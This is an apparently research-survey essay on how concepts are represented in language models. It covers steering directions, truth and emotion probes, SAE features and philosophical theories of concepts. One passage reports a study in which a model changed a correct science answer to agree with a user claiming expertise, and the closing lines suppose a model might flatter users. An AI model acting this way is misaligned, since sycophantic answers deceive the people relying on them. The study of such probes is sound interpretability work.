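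Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

They also computed, for each concept, the direction that would promote it most in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles. In later layers they were more similar, but their cosine stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. When a direction from one context was tested in another, its alignment was at most 0.4 times that of the best direction there, and less than 0.1 times in early layers.

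A fixed direction may still reach more than 0.4, because each of these directions was the best for a single context and needn't be the best compromise across many. A difference-in-means direction averages over many passages and may well transfer better. But the result shows that the direction that will work elsewhere can't be identified from any one context.

The formula also suggests a way to improve probes. Only a few dozen directions, about 1% of the activation space's dimensions, account for most of a typical activation's influence on the output. An ordinary probe can use any direction that helps it detect the concept, including ones with almost no influence on the output. Shafran and Geva therefore trained *causal probes*, which can use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for a concept. Causal probes steered better than ordinary probes, with a median improvement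 ranging from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

Causal probes often did about as well as difference-in-means directions, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the difference in means steers better than the best detector. But a causal probe is still one fixed direction, and the restriction that improves its capacity doesn't ensure that it is well aligned in a new context.

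### A thousand words in six framings

Factuality is an unusual concept because a speaker's role obviously affects what counts as the right answer. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied ordinary words instead. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others that direct attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is its activation in one of these five sentences minus its activation in the neutral one.

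A researcher could easily correct for a framing that moved all words in the same way. Hu and colleagues found that the direction explaining the most variation among the displacements accounts for only 7–15% of it, and they conclude that no single direction dominates.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because words move partly together as well as each in its own way. This kind of analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first, so the 7–15% describes how words differ from the average, not how large the average is. Another of their measures implies that a typical displacement points about 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions.

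The two parts have different consequences for a unit. If μ is the average displacement and δ is the part specific to a word, the word's score changes by

v·μ + v·δ

The first term is the same for every word, so it leaves their order unchanged, and a researcher can correct for it by adjusting the threshold. The second term can change the order, which adjusting the threshold can't undo. But a change in order isn't necessarily an error. If "squid" should count as a fish in the kitchen but not in biology, while "cod" counts in both, the difference has to come from the second term.

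The word-specific part correlated modestly with properties of the word, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. Words for concrete things moved in more uniform directions than abstract words, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

### Does stability lie in the relations?

Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because their relations to each other stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. On this view, something is the concept of a robin because it is close to the concept of a sparrow and far from the concept of a chair, wherever the three are in activation space. This would resolve the dilemma without a fixed prototype.

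Their main evidence is that different models agree on the relations. In one test, they predicted how a word would move in a target model by averaging how other words moved there, giving more weight to words that moved like it in a different model, the source. With Qwen2.5 7B as the source, this worked clearly better than shuffled weights in all three target models, so words that move alike in one model tend to move alike in others.

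However, agreement between models doesn't show stability between contexts, because two models could agree perfectly about how words relate in each framing even if those relations changed completely from one framing to the next. Some relations do change for people. Medin and Shoben found that people judge grey to be more similar to white than to black for hair, but more similar to black for clouds.

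Stable relations between activations also wouldn't be enough to keep a unit's readout correct. Suppose a robin has the activation (3, 1), a chair has (1, 3), and the "bird" direction is (1, −1). The robin scores 2 and the chair −2. If a new context reverses the sign of every number in the activations, the distance and angle between them stay the same, but the robin scores −2 and the chair 2. A researcher could fix this by recomputing the direction from a few known birds and non-birds in the new context.

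That repair works only if the known examples move together with the cases of interest, and in the chakras conversation they didn't. Before the conversation, true answers about chakras were on the same side as true answers about science, but afterwards they were on the same side as false ones, so for factuality the relations themselves changed. Checking the probe on general facts would have shown that it still worked, even though it was misclassifying answers about chakras.

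Relations between ordinary words may be more stable. To test this, one could measure the similarities among the same words in two contexts within a single model, such as squid, cod and salmon in recipes and in biology texts. One could also check whether a "fish" direction found in one context still classifies the words correctly in the other.

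## Do labels describe a stereotype instead of the concept?

A label can easily describe a stereotype instead of the concept, because labels and probes both come from a limited set of examples, and typical cases often dominate such sets. The clearest evidence comes from probes for truth, some of which classify the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia" as false. The evidence on emotions is more mixed, since few tests use texts that contain an emotion without its stereotype, or the stereotype without the emotion.

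### Grandmothers and bridge players

The stereotype of a grandmother as old and grey-haired wrongly excludes a grandmother of 38 and wrongly includes a grey-haired woman without grandchildren. People know that having a grandchild makes a woman a grandmother, but they still use the stereotype. In a 1982 study by Landau, which Hampton describes, children and adults picked suitable pictures for "grandmother", and their choices reflected both the definition and the stereotyped age and appearance.

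The objection to prototype theory is that a word's meaning should determine what the word applies to, and a stereotype can't do that. This objection is strongest for words with a definition, such as kinship terms or "British citizen". It is less clear that most everyday words have a meaning that a stereotype could misrepresent. In 2015 the English Bridge Union went to the High Court because Sport England wouldn't recognise bridge as a sport, and the arguments covered how much physical activity bridge involves compared with rifle shooting. If even lawyers can't find a definition of "sport", a label based on tennis and football may be as accurate as any other.

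Concepts with a clear criterion are therefore the best ones for testing units. Truth is a convenient example, because a researcher can check whether a statement is true without considering how typical it is.

### Do baby ducks have webbed feet?

Even if a stereotype isn't a meaning, people might use it as a default, assuming that an unfamiliar kind of duck is like other ducks until they learn otherwise. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*. People judged "Baby ducks have webbed feet" less likely to be true than "Ducks have webbed feet", and "Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet" less likely still. Adding "quacking" also lowered the ratings, even though quacking is normal for ducks.

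Connolly and colleagues conclude that complex concepts don't inherit the stereotypes of their parts, even by default. On their view, "baby duck" joins the concepts "baby" and "duck" without changing either, and people use general knowledge to work out what baby ducks are like. They also argue that defaulting to the stereotype would be unreliable, because each added modifier takes the phrase further from the original noun.

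Jönsson and Hampton reply that the experiment exaggerates the effect. Different groups of people had rated the two versions of each sentence, so nobody had compared them. When Jönsson and Hampton showed people both versions and asked which was more likely, or whether they were equally likely, most answers were "equally likely":

| Type of modifier | Example | "Equally likely" |
| --- | --- | --- |
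| typical | Flightless penguins live in cold climates | 69% |
| one atypical | Solitary penguins live in cold climates | 61% |
| two atypical | Solitary migrant penguins live in cold climates | 60% |

They then asked people to explain their other answers. When people had preferred the plain sentence to one with an atypical modifier, in 77% of the meaningful explanations they said either that the plain sentence was the more sensible thing to say or that they knew a relevant fact, for example that unripe peaches are less juicy. By this count, an unexplained loss of confidence occurred in fewer than one in ten comparisons.

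This is good evidence that people often carry the stereotype over, but it may understate the modifier effect. Seeing the two sentences together makes it obvious that being solitary has nothing to do with climate, and people may invent a sensible reason for an answer after giving it.

Jönsson and Hampton also deny that prototype theories predict perfect inheritance. In Hampton's composite model, averaging halves the weight of a property that only the noun has, but the relative strength of the noun's properties should still carry over. It did to some extent. People's ratings of how likely a property was for the plain noun correlated at 0.41 with their ratings for the noun with one atypical modifier, and at 0.45 with two.

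### Lithuanian strawberries

Jönsson and Hampton's best evidence for prototypes comes from sentences with "all". Among people who expressed a preference, "All strawberries have seeds" seemed more likely to be true than "All Lithuanian strawberries have seeds". But the first sentence can't be true unless the second is, because Lithuanian strawberries are strawberries. Jönsson and Hampton call this mistake the *inverse conjunction fallacy*, and it persisted when they wrote "every single strawberry" or "100% of strawberries".

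The fallacy makes sense if people judge such sentences by similarity to a prototype, because a Lithuanian strawberry seems a little further from the usual kind. It is hard to see why people would miss that one group includes the other if they simply join two unchanged concepts and then reason about the result.

A modifier can be a good reason for less confidence when the claim isn't about all members. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 strawberries are sweet, and that a modifier picks out n of them at random. The best estimate is still that 90% of them are sweet, but the typical error of that estimate is

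√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

where p = 0.9 and N = 1,000. This is about 9 percentage points for a group of 10, 1 point for a group of 500, and zero for all 1,000. So it is rational to keep the default but trust it less for unusual subgroups, as Jönsson and Hampton argue, though they doubt that people actually reason this way. The formula gives no excuse for the fallacy, because if all strawberries have seeds then p = 1 and the error is zero for every group.

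### Defaults in language models

"Birds can fly" is a *generic*, a general statement that people accept despite exceptions. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) presents a framework for generating examples that fit a generic, such as "Owls can fly", and exceptions to it, such as "Penguins can't fly". A language model that used the stereotype as the meaning of "bird" would also attribute flight to penguins.

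*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on more formal patterns of this kind. In one, the model is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird and a sparrow. Being a sparrow is irrelevant, so the model should still conclude that Tweety flies. In another, the model is told that animals don't fly, that birds are animals that fly, and that ostriches are birds that don't fly. It should infer that birds other than ostriches fly and that animals other than birds don't.

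Matching the sparrow pattern requires ignoring an irrelevant detail, as most people did with the solitary penguins. A model that reasons well about defaults should therefore show no modifier effect when the modifier is irrelevant, whereas a model that imitates human judgments should show a small one. One could compare the probability a model assigns to "true" after "Ducks have webbed feet" and after "Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet". Adding "all" to both sentences would make the test more informative, because a lower probability for the modified sentence would then be an error on any theory of concepts.

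Some modifiers cancel a noun's default properties. A rotten apple, for example, is no longer crisp. The dataset for *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* contains 1,613 such cancelled properties, and in one of its tasks, a model must name a property that a phrase cancels. A model that attached the noun's stereotype to every phrase would fail this task. But all these tests assess only a model's written answers. A unit or its label can still be stereotyped when those answers are correct, and the stereotype could come from labelling or from training.

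### Labels from the strongest activations

Researchers usually label a unit by having a model describe the passages on which the unit is most active. Suppose a unit responds to every mention of a grandmother, but most strongly when she is old and knitting. The model would receive mostly passages about old women knitting, and might reasonably label the unit "elderly women".

Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in 2021 as an "interpretability illusion". In the language model BERT, the passages that most activated a neuron could suggest one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another. Each collection covered only a small part of English, so a pattern in those passages could come from the collection as much as from the neuron.

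*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) tries to improve on this by giving each unit several descriptions:

1. It collects 1,000 text excerpts spread across the top 1% of the unit's activity, instead of only the very strongest.
2. It sorts them by meaning into five clusters.
3. It has a language model describe each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts.

One neuron in GPT-2 XL had previously been considered "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to represent a single concept. PRISM found that it responded to text about quantities and periods of time, text about personal experiences and opinions, and "a" or "an" before a noun. A single label would have left out most of these patterns.

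To score a description, the researchers generate new texts that fit it and check whether they activate the unit more than control texts do. The measure is AUROC, here the chance that a random fitting text activates the unit more than a random control text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for neurons in GPT-2 XL:

| Descriptions used | Best of the five | Average of the five |
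| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| taken at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best-of-five figures make the descriptions look better than they are, since even borrowed descriptions reach 0.65 when the best of several is chosen. The averages are a fairer comparison. They show that the descriptions carry some information, but a typical one only weakly predicts when the neuron is active.

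Giving the grandmother unit several descriptions would help only if the top 1% of its activity included family trees and young grandmothers as well as knitting. If those cases activated the unit only weakly, PRISM's descriptions would leave them out. A researcher could check for this by writing test passages based on the definition of "grandmother", with grandmothers of all ages, and measuring the unit's activity on them.

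### What a truth probe learns from cities

A probe doesn't need a label after training, but it can learn anything its training examples share. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show where in a model this happens. They trained linear probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on statements with "not". This table shows why the training set is ambiguous:

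| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |

A probe for truth and a probe for matching places give the same answers in the first two rows and opposite answers in the last two. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on new statements without "not", but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. That means they ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one, as a probe for matching places would.

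From the middle layers on, probes trained on the same statements also worked on negated ones. The stock examples therefore fit both the right concept and a wrong one, and which one the probe learns depends on what the layer has computed. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10% for one that doesn't. The two were equal at layer 12, and the second explained more in later layers.

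Counting causes difficulty, as negation does. Poulis and colleagues also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the model's activations did contain much of the answer, but along a different direction. The longer lists also make the sentences longer, which could explain part of the drop.

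These models have at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, though it cautions that truth probes may not measure truth.

### Truth, honesty and what the user expects

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions, such as "a triangle has three sides", could also classify statements about fiction, such as "Frodo carried the Ring". This is strong evidence that a probe can learn more than the subject matter of its examples.

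The same probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies in this case, because the user expects false ones.

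With that scoring, a probe for factual truth should get an AUROC close to 0 on the dishonest person's statements, and a probe for what the user expects should get one close to 1. The probes' actual scores were not close to either value. A probe trained on the dishonest person's statements and tested on ordinary truths got about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But to do well on the dishonest person's statements, the probe had to score the false ones as honest, so "factually true" can't be the right label for its direction. Something like "honest, given the instructions" would fit better. By contrast, the direction that Lampinen and colleagues trained on both opposite day and ordinary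 questions still marked the true answers.

The model also doesn't seem to use the general direction. Steering it along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while steering it along the general direction slightly reduced its performance.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

When a probe fails on new text, a better probe might still succeed, so Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on altered text in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered it by adding typos, negating statements, translating them into French and Spanish, or reordering the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual the altered text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

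Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became more unusual, even for probes trained on such text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the decline was steeper when the researchers used the probability the model gave to "true" instead of a probe. So part of the decline comes from the model, although typos and machine translation can also damage a statement enough to make it hard for anyone to judge.

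This resembles a typicality effect, because a model separates truth from falsehood best in sentences worded like those it was trained on. The reason may be that models encode something close to a stereotype of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" found in earlier work as consistency with the majority of training examples. "Widely stated" would then be a more accurate label than "true", since common misconceptions are widely stated but false. But the same paper reports that models with enough training also develop a more abstract truth dimension, which doesn't depend on particular words.

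### Emotions in stock stories

Emotions are harder to check than facts about cities, and the training examples are more obviously stereotypical. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each emotion from Claude's activations on these stories, and also removed the main directions of variation in neutral text.

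The instructions barred Claude from using the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so that the resulting direction would represent the emotion and not the word. This rule doesn't prevent stock scenes. According to Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues caution that their probes may be biased towards "stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion". *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) computed such directions in Google's Gemma from 205,200 new stories by Claude, and describes them as representing emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction, not as it occurs in natural text.

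Comparing directions from different writers' stories can show how much they depend on the writer. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), two smaller models wrote stories about the same 171 emotions and 100 topics. A direction that captures the emotion, rather than a writer's habits, should be much the same in both collections.

### Can word associations explain the result?

Banning a word from a story leaves the vocabulary that usually surrounds it. In one of Claude's stories about desperation, a man faces arrest, has lost his job, and his wife has left him. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much this kind of vocabulary alone could explain. He replaced the model's activations with averages of static word vectors, which ignore word order and context, and applied the same method to 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under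 the same ban.

The averaged word vectors gave the right emotion for 41–51% of new stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. A direction computed only from the vectors for the emotion names was right for 28–33%. So an emotion direction that works on stories that never name the emotion may represent only typical vocabulary. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models represent nothing more, and points to other tests whose results word vectors can't explain.

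In the best of these, Sofroniew and colleagues kept the wording almost constant and changed a number. A user says they have taken some amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and the activity of the emotion directions changes as the dose goes from safe to dangerous. An average of word vectors can't easily explain this, because the danger depends on the number and the drug together. The test shows that the fear direction doesn't just track frightening words. But an overdose is a stock example of something frightening, so the test leaves open whether the direction responds to less stereotypical fears.

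Keeman has a larger set of 192 emotional scenes that contain no emotion words, each with a neutral version. In one scene, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the brother has co-signed the account and the balance has grown. In Keeman's earlier study of 96 such scenes, probes in six models told emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly. The probes were 1–7% less accurate at telling eight emotions apart in these scenes than in texts with emotion words.

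The perfect score on these scenes can't come from detecting emotion words, but it could still come from detecting related words such as "death" and "violations". Such words appear more often in the emotional scenes than in the neutral ones, which is why a sentiment dictionary also found a significant difference between the two. Running Barenholtz's word-vector test on the scenes would show how much of the score these words can explain.

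### Injuries that don't hurt

Research on pain comes closest to a test with the grey-haired woman who has no grandchildren. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026), whose work Barenholtz re-examines, computed a pain direction in 25 models from short first-person sentences. They subtracted the average for sentences about fear, other negative emotions and neutral matters from the average for sentences about pain. They also wrote sentences in which someone has an injury, which is part of the stereotype of pain, but explicitly feels no pain.

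The painless injuries scored between −0.4 and +0.3, depending on the model, on a scale where painful sentences average about +0.7 and the comparison sentences about −0.7. That is between a fifth and almost three-quarters of the way from the comparison sentences to the painful ones. So the directions do separate painless injuries from real pain, but in many cases the injury still seems to raise the score. Static word vectors gave −0.07 to −0.67, so getting this far doesn't require a language model.

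The choice of comparison sentences also affects whether "pain" looks like the right label. When the sentences subtracted to compute the pain direction included some about fear, its cosine with a fear direction was only 0.12, which would suggest that pain and fear are almost unrelated. Computing both directions against neutral sentences instead raised the cosine to 0.58. The same change raised the cosine with negative emotion from 0.21 to 0.77, which makes "distress" a strong alternative to "pain" as a label.

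The other half of the grandmother test would use examples of pain without its usual signs. The existing pain direction can't be tested this way, because the sentences used to compute it already included social and psychological pain as well as knife wounds. A researcher could instead compute the direction from physical injuries alone and check whether a painful humiliation scores higher on it than an injury that doesn't hurt.

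## Do other theories of concepts fit model units better?

Other theories of concepts fit some facts about units better than prototype theory does, but none of them removes all four problems. These theories matter because one could object that units were never prototypes, in which case prototype theory's failures may tell us little about units.

The objection doesn't apply to difference-in-means directions, which work by prototype matching whichever theory of human concepts is right. It also doesn't cast doubt on absorption or the chakras reversal, because researchers observed both directly. But it has some force for SAE features and for whatever concepts the model itself uses.

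| Theory | What a unit would be | What it escapes | New problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomism | a symbol with no inner structure | typicality, stereotypes and, in principle, combination | which causes fix its content, and which are errors |
| Conceptual spaces | a region, or one dimension of a space | typicality, and part of the combination problem | finding the right dimensions and boundaries |
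| Theory-based accounts | at most a small part of a concept | typicality and stereotypes | one new belief can change every concept |
| Pluralism | one of several kinds of concept | whatever doesn't apply to its kind | what the kinds have in common |

### Symbols that misfire

According to atomism, which Jerry Fodor defended, the concept "dog" is a symbol without parts, and it is about dogs because dogs cause it to occur. If units are such symbols, a poor description of their examples doesn't change what they represent. A unit could represent grandmothers even if every researcher called it "elderly women".

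But other things also cause the symbol to occur. Someone who sees a fox in bad light may think "dog". This seems like a mistake, but perhaps the symbol means "dog or fox" and the thought is true. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. It also arises for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Those responses may be errors, or the feature may mean something broader than the bridge.

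The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews the main solutions. In one, a symbol means only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light. This requires defining which conditions are normal, and for a language model it is unclear whether opposite day is abnormal or just another context.

Another solution appeals to function. The mercury in a thermometer responds to air pressure as well as temperature, but its function is to measure temperature. A unit might get its function from training. One objection is that nobody can say when a person has finished learning a concept, but this is less of a problem for a model, whose weights usually stop changing at a known point. A second objection still applies to models. A fox would also have activated the unit during training, so the training fits "dog or fox" just as well as "dog".

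Fodor's own solution is that foxes cause the dog symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would too, but foxes could stop without dogs stopping. This test gives an odd result for a graded unit. In the toy bird prototype, a robin scores 12, a penguin scores 6, and the threshold is 5. Raising the threshold to 7 stops only penguins from activating the unit, while raising it to 13 stops both. The unit's response to penguins therefore depends on its response to robins, so by Fodor's test it means something like "robin" and activates on penguins by mistake. But giving "sings" a weight of −10 stops robins and not penguins. Unless there is a reason to prefer one change over the other, the test doesn't settle what the unit means, and changing the threshold makes the answer depend on typicality again.

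A more promising approach is to look at what the rest of the system does with the unit. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that a unit's content depends on this as well as on what causes the unit to activate. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a network that judges whether two shapes are the same. If part of the network treats two different shapes as the same, and this makes the network give the wrong label, it is natural to say that this part misrepresents them. Similarly, if the bridge feature made a model state facts about the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about another landmark, that would suggest a misfire. If the model used the feature to answer correctly, the broader meaning would be more plausible.

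### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made an early attempt to settle such questions by experiment. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, they turned several of Fodor's requirements for concepts into tests. They generated images of 18 invented classes, such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and either clean or fuzzy edges. They ran the images through five image networks, then used linear classifiers to predict the class from the activations and linear probes to detect its three components.

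| Test | Requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | The system labels images by their layout, shape and edges | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Same type in every context | A probe for "vertical" works on classes it wasn't trained on | Passed, with about 75% correct after training on one class per concept, and more after training on many |
| Modular | Removing the layout leaves shape and edges detectable | Mostly passed |
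| Causal | Removing the layout stops the system from distinguishing classes that differ only in layout | All five networks failed |

Guessing would get 5.6% of the classes and a third of the layouts or shapes right. The first result depended partly on the training images. When each class nearly always had its own colour in training, even the pretrained networks did worse on images where colour no longer indicated the class, though they still got about 75% right.

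The failed test matters because Fodor requires concepts to be causes. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may represent "dax" as its own symbol, alongside its components, and that the classifier uses only this symbol. They checked whether the components at least come first. Classes became recognisable only after their components did, and with about the accuracy expected from combining them. But on individual images, the errors mostly didn't match until the final layer, which left the question open.

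The removal method could also explain the failure. It deletes directions that separate one concept from another, and the reported results come from deleting only the strongest direction, so others may still encode the layout. Deleting more directions damaged every concept. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosopher Harding also argues that this method can't distinguish the intended concept from a confounding one.

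*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses an erasure method after which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Repeating the causal test with this method would be much more informative than the original test.

Two later studies of models that process both images and text suggest that concept directions can be causes, but often not the only ones:

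- *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tried to make models report a blue triangle instead of a red square without affecting a third object. Directions from ordinary probes worked 0–2% of the time. In one model, directions from constrained probes worked 46.8% of the time and directions from averages 35.9%.
- *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that the same concept directions influence answers to different questions about an image. But when a question required an extra step of reasoning, most of the answers that the selected components could restore didn't depend on them, so other parts of the model probably supported those answers too.

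This fits atomism only partly. A symbol that causes behaviour should make a difference when a researcher removes it, unless the model keeps copies.

### Regions and circles

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a concept is a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as sweetness or hue. Anything inside the region is a member of the concept, and it is more typical the closer it is to the centre. A penguin can therefore be near the edge of the bird region and still be fully a bird.

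Regions also help explain the typicality of pet fish. Suppose that animals lie along a line, with pets between 0 and 6 and fish between 4 and 10. Pet fish occupy the overlap, from 4 to 6, centred on 5. A goldfish at 5 is two units from the centre of each original region, at 3 and 7, but it is as typical as a pet fish can be. So a fixed rule, taking the centre of the overlap, gets the typicality right. But the rule doesn't explain why pet birds live in cages, and it doesn't allow for overextension, because everything in the overlap is in both regions.

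*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that the overlap of two SAE features, meaning the tokens on which both are active, can also express a concept that no single feature has. Describing the overlap is less reliable. One overlap was described as farming terms, but that description led back to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

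Conceptual spaces are only partly a rival to prototype theory, because the nearest-prototype rule also divides a space into regions. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, use prototypes to find the dimensions of a conceptual space. To find sweetness, they take a model's vector for a description such as "a very sweet food".

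The best evidence for going beyond single directions comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025). They looked for multidimensional features that don't split into simpler ones, meaning that no rotation separates them into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they are independent, and dog breeds might fail it because a dog usually has only one breed.

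By grouping SAE features with similar directions, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, as well as the months. If Monday is day 0, then day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A unit that points towards Monday in this plane scores 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, −0.22 on Saturday and Wednesday, and −0.90 on Thursday and Friday. With a threshold of 0.8, it detects Monday perfectly. But its lower scores reflect how far each day is from Monday in the week, so it would be a mistake to read them as typicality. The average of the seven days is the centre of the circle, which isn't close to any day, so averaging removes what distinguishes them.

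Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, the models got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of its activation to the average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In one layer of Mistral, they also tried points all over the plane, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 of 49 right, so a model can have a well-organised representation without being able to use it for a task.

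This is strong evidence that some concepts need two dimensions, but weak evidence that most do. Days and months are cyclical, so a circle suits them unusually well. In GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups of features, but Engels and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

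### Concepts as parts of a theory

On theory-based accounts, a concept gets its content from its role in explanations, so neither typicality nor a stereotype determines what it applies to. No single unit could be a concept in this sense, because the concept's content lies in its connections to everything else.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes a less demanding standard, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, removing the part that represents addition should leave the model unable to do sums it could do before. Freiesleben finds the evidence that individual parts such as neurons meet both conditions "very weak". This conclusion applies less strongly to directions,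 which can spread over many neurons.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) sets similar conditions. It identifies activity that predicts whether a model will treat a sentence as coherent, but argues that this activity would count as a concept only if it worked under new systems of rules, generalized across domains and models, and helped cause the model's judgments.

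A full theory-based account makes concepts very hard to share. If every belief about dogs helps determine the concept of a dog, two people with different beliefs about dogs have different concepts. Likewise, any further training could change all of a model's concepts at once, and no label could carry over from one model to another. The suggestion that stability lies in the relations between concepts has the same weakness wherever those relations change. Considering only a unit's role in one task, as in the example of the two shapes, reduces the problem but justifies the label only for that task.

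### Several kinds of concept, or none

Perhaps no single theory is right, because "concept" covers several kinds of thing. Prototypes may explain quick sorting, and theories may explain considered judgments. In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) propose that a concept is a symbol without inner structure, linked to several structures such as prototypes and theories. Other pluralists say that people have several concepts of a cat.

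According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edouard Machery goes further and argues that prototypes, theories and the other structures called concepts have too little in common to form a scientific kind. He concludes that psychologists should stop using the word "concept" and study each structure separately. Some critics reply that a kind can be useful because of what its members do, even if they work differently. Kwong (2014), in *Why Concepts Should Not Be Pluralized or Eliminated*, defends atomism as an alternative to both pluralism and Machery's view.

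Pluralism fits the evidence from models fairly well. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness was not the best one for steering it, and a pluralist needn't decide which is the real concept. The 2025 paper *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* describes models' representations of objects as combining definition-like structure with gradedness. SAEs find more or fewer features depending on their settings, and Williams and colleagues argue that there needn't be one correct way to divide up a model. They think the best way depends on the purpose, such as controlling the model's outputs or detecting deception.

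But if a prototype of cats excludes very unusual cats that a theory of cats includes, it is unclear why both count as concepts of a cat. Two "bird" units raise the same question if one activates for penguins and the other doesn't. Pluralism can also be used to excuse any failure, since a unit that fails the test for one kind of concept could always be called another kind. To avoid this, a researcher has to say in advance what a unit is supposed to do. Machery's advice would be useful here. The researcher would report that a direction detects passages about birds, or that adding it makes a model write about birds, without claiming that the direction is the concept of a bird.

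### Does a model compute only with nameable features?

According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, a model does all its computation with features that people could name. This goes beyond the strong linear representation hypothesis, because an activation could be a sum of directions that no one could name.

Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer shows how the hypothesis could be wrong. We can sensibly say that the computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in its program represents this. The tendency comes from how the whole program works. A language model might similarly flatter its users without having a feature for flattery.

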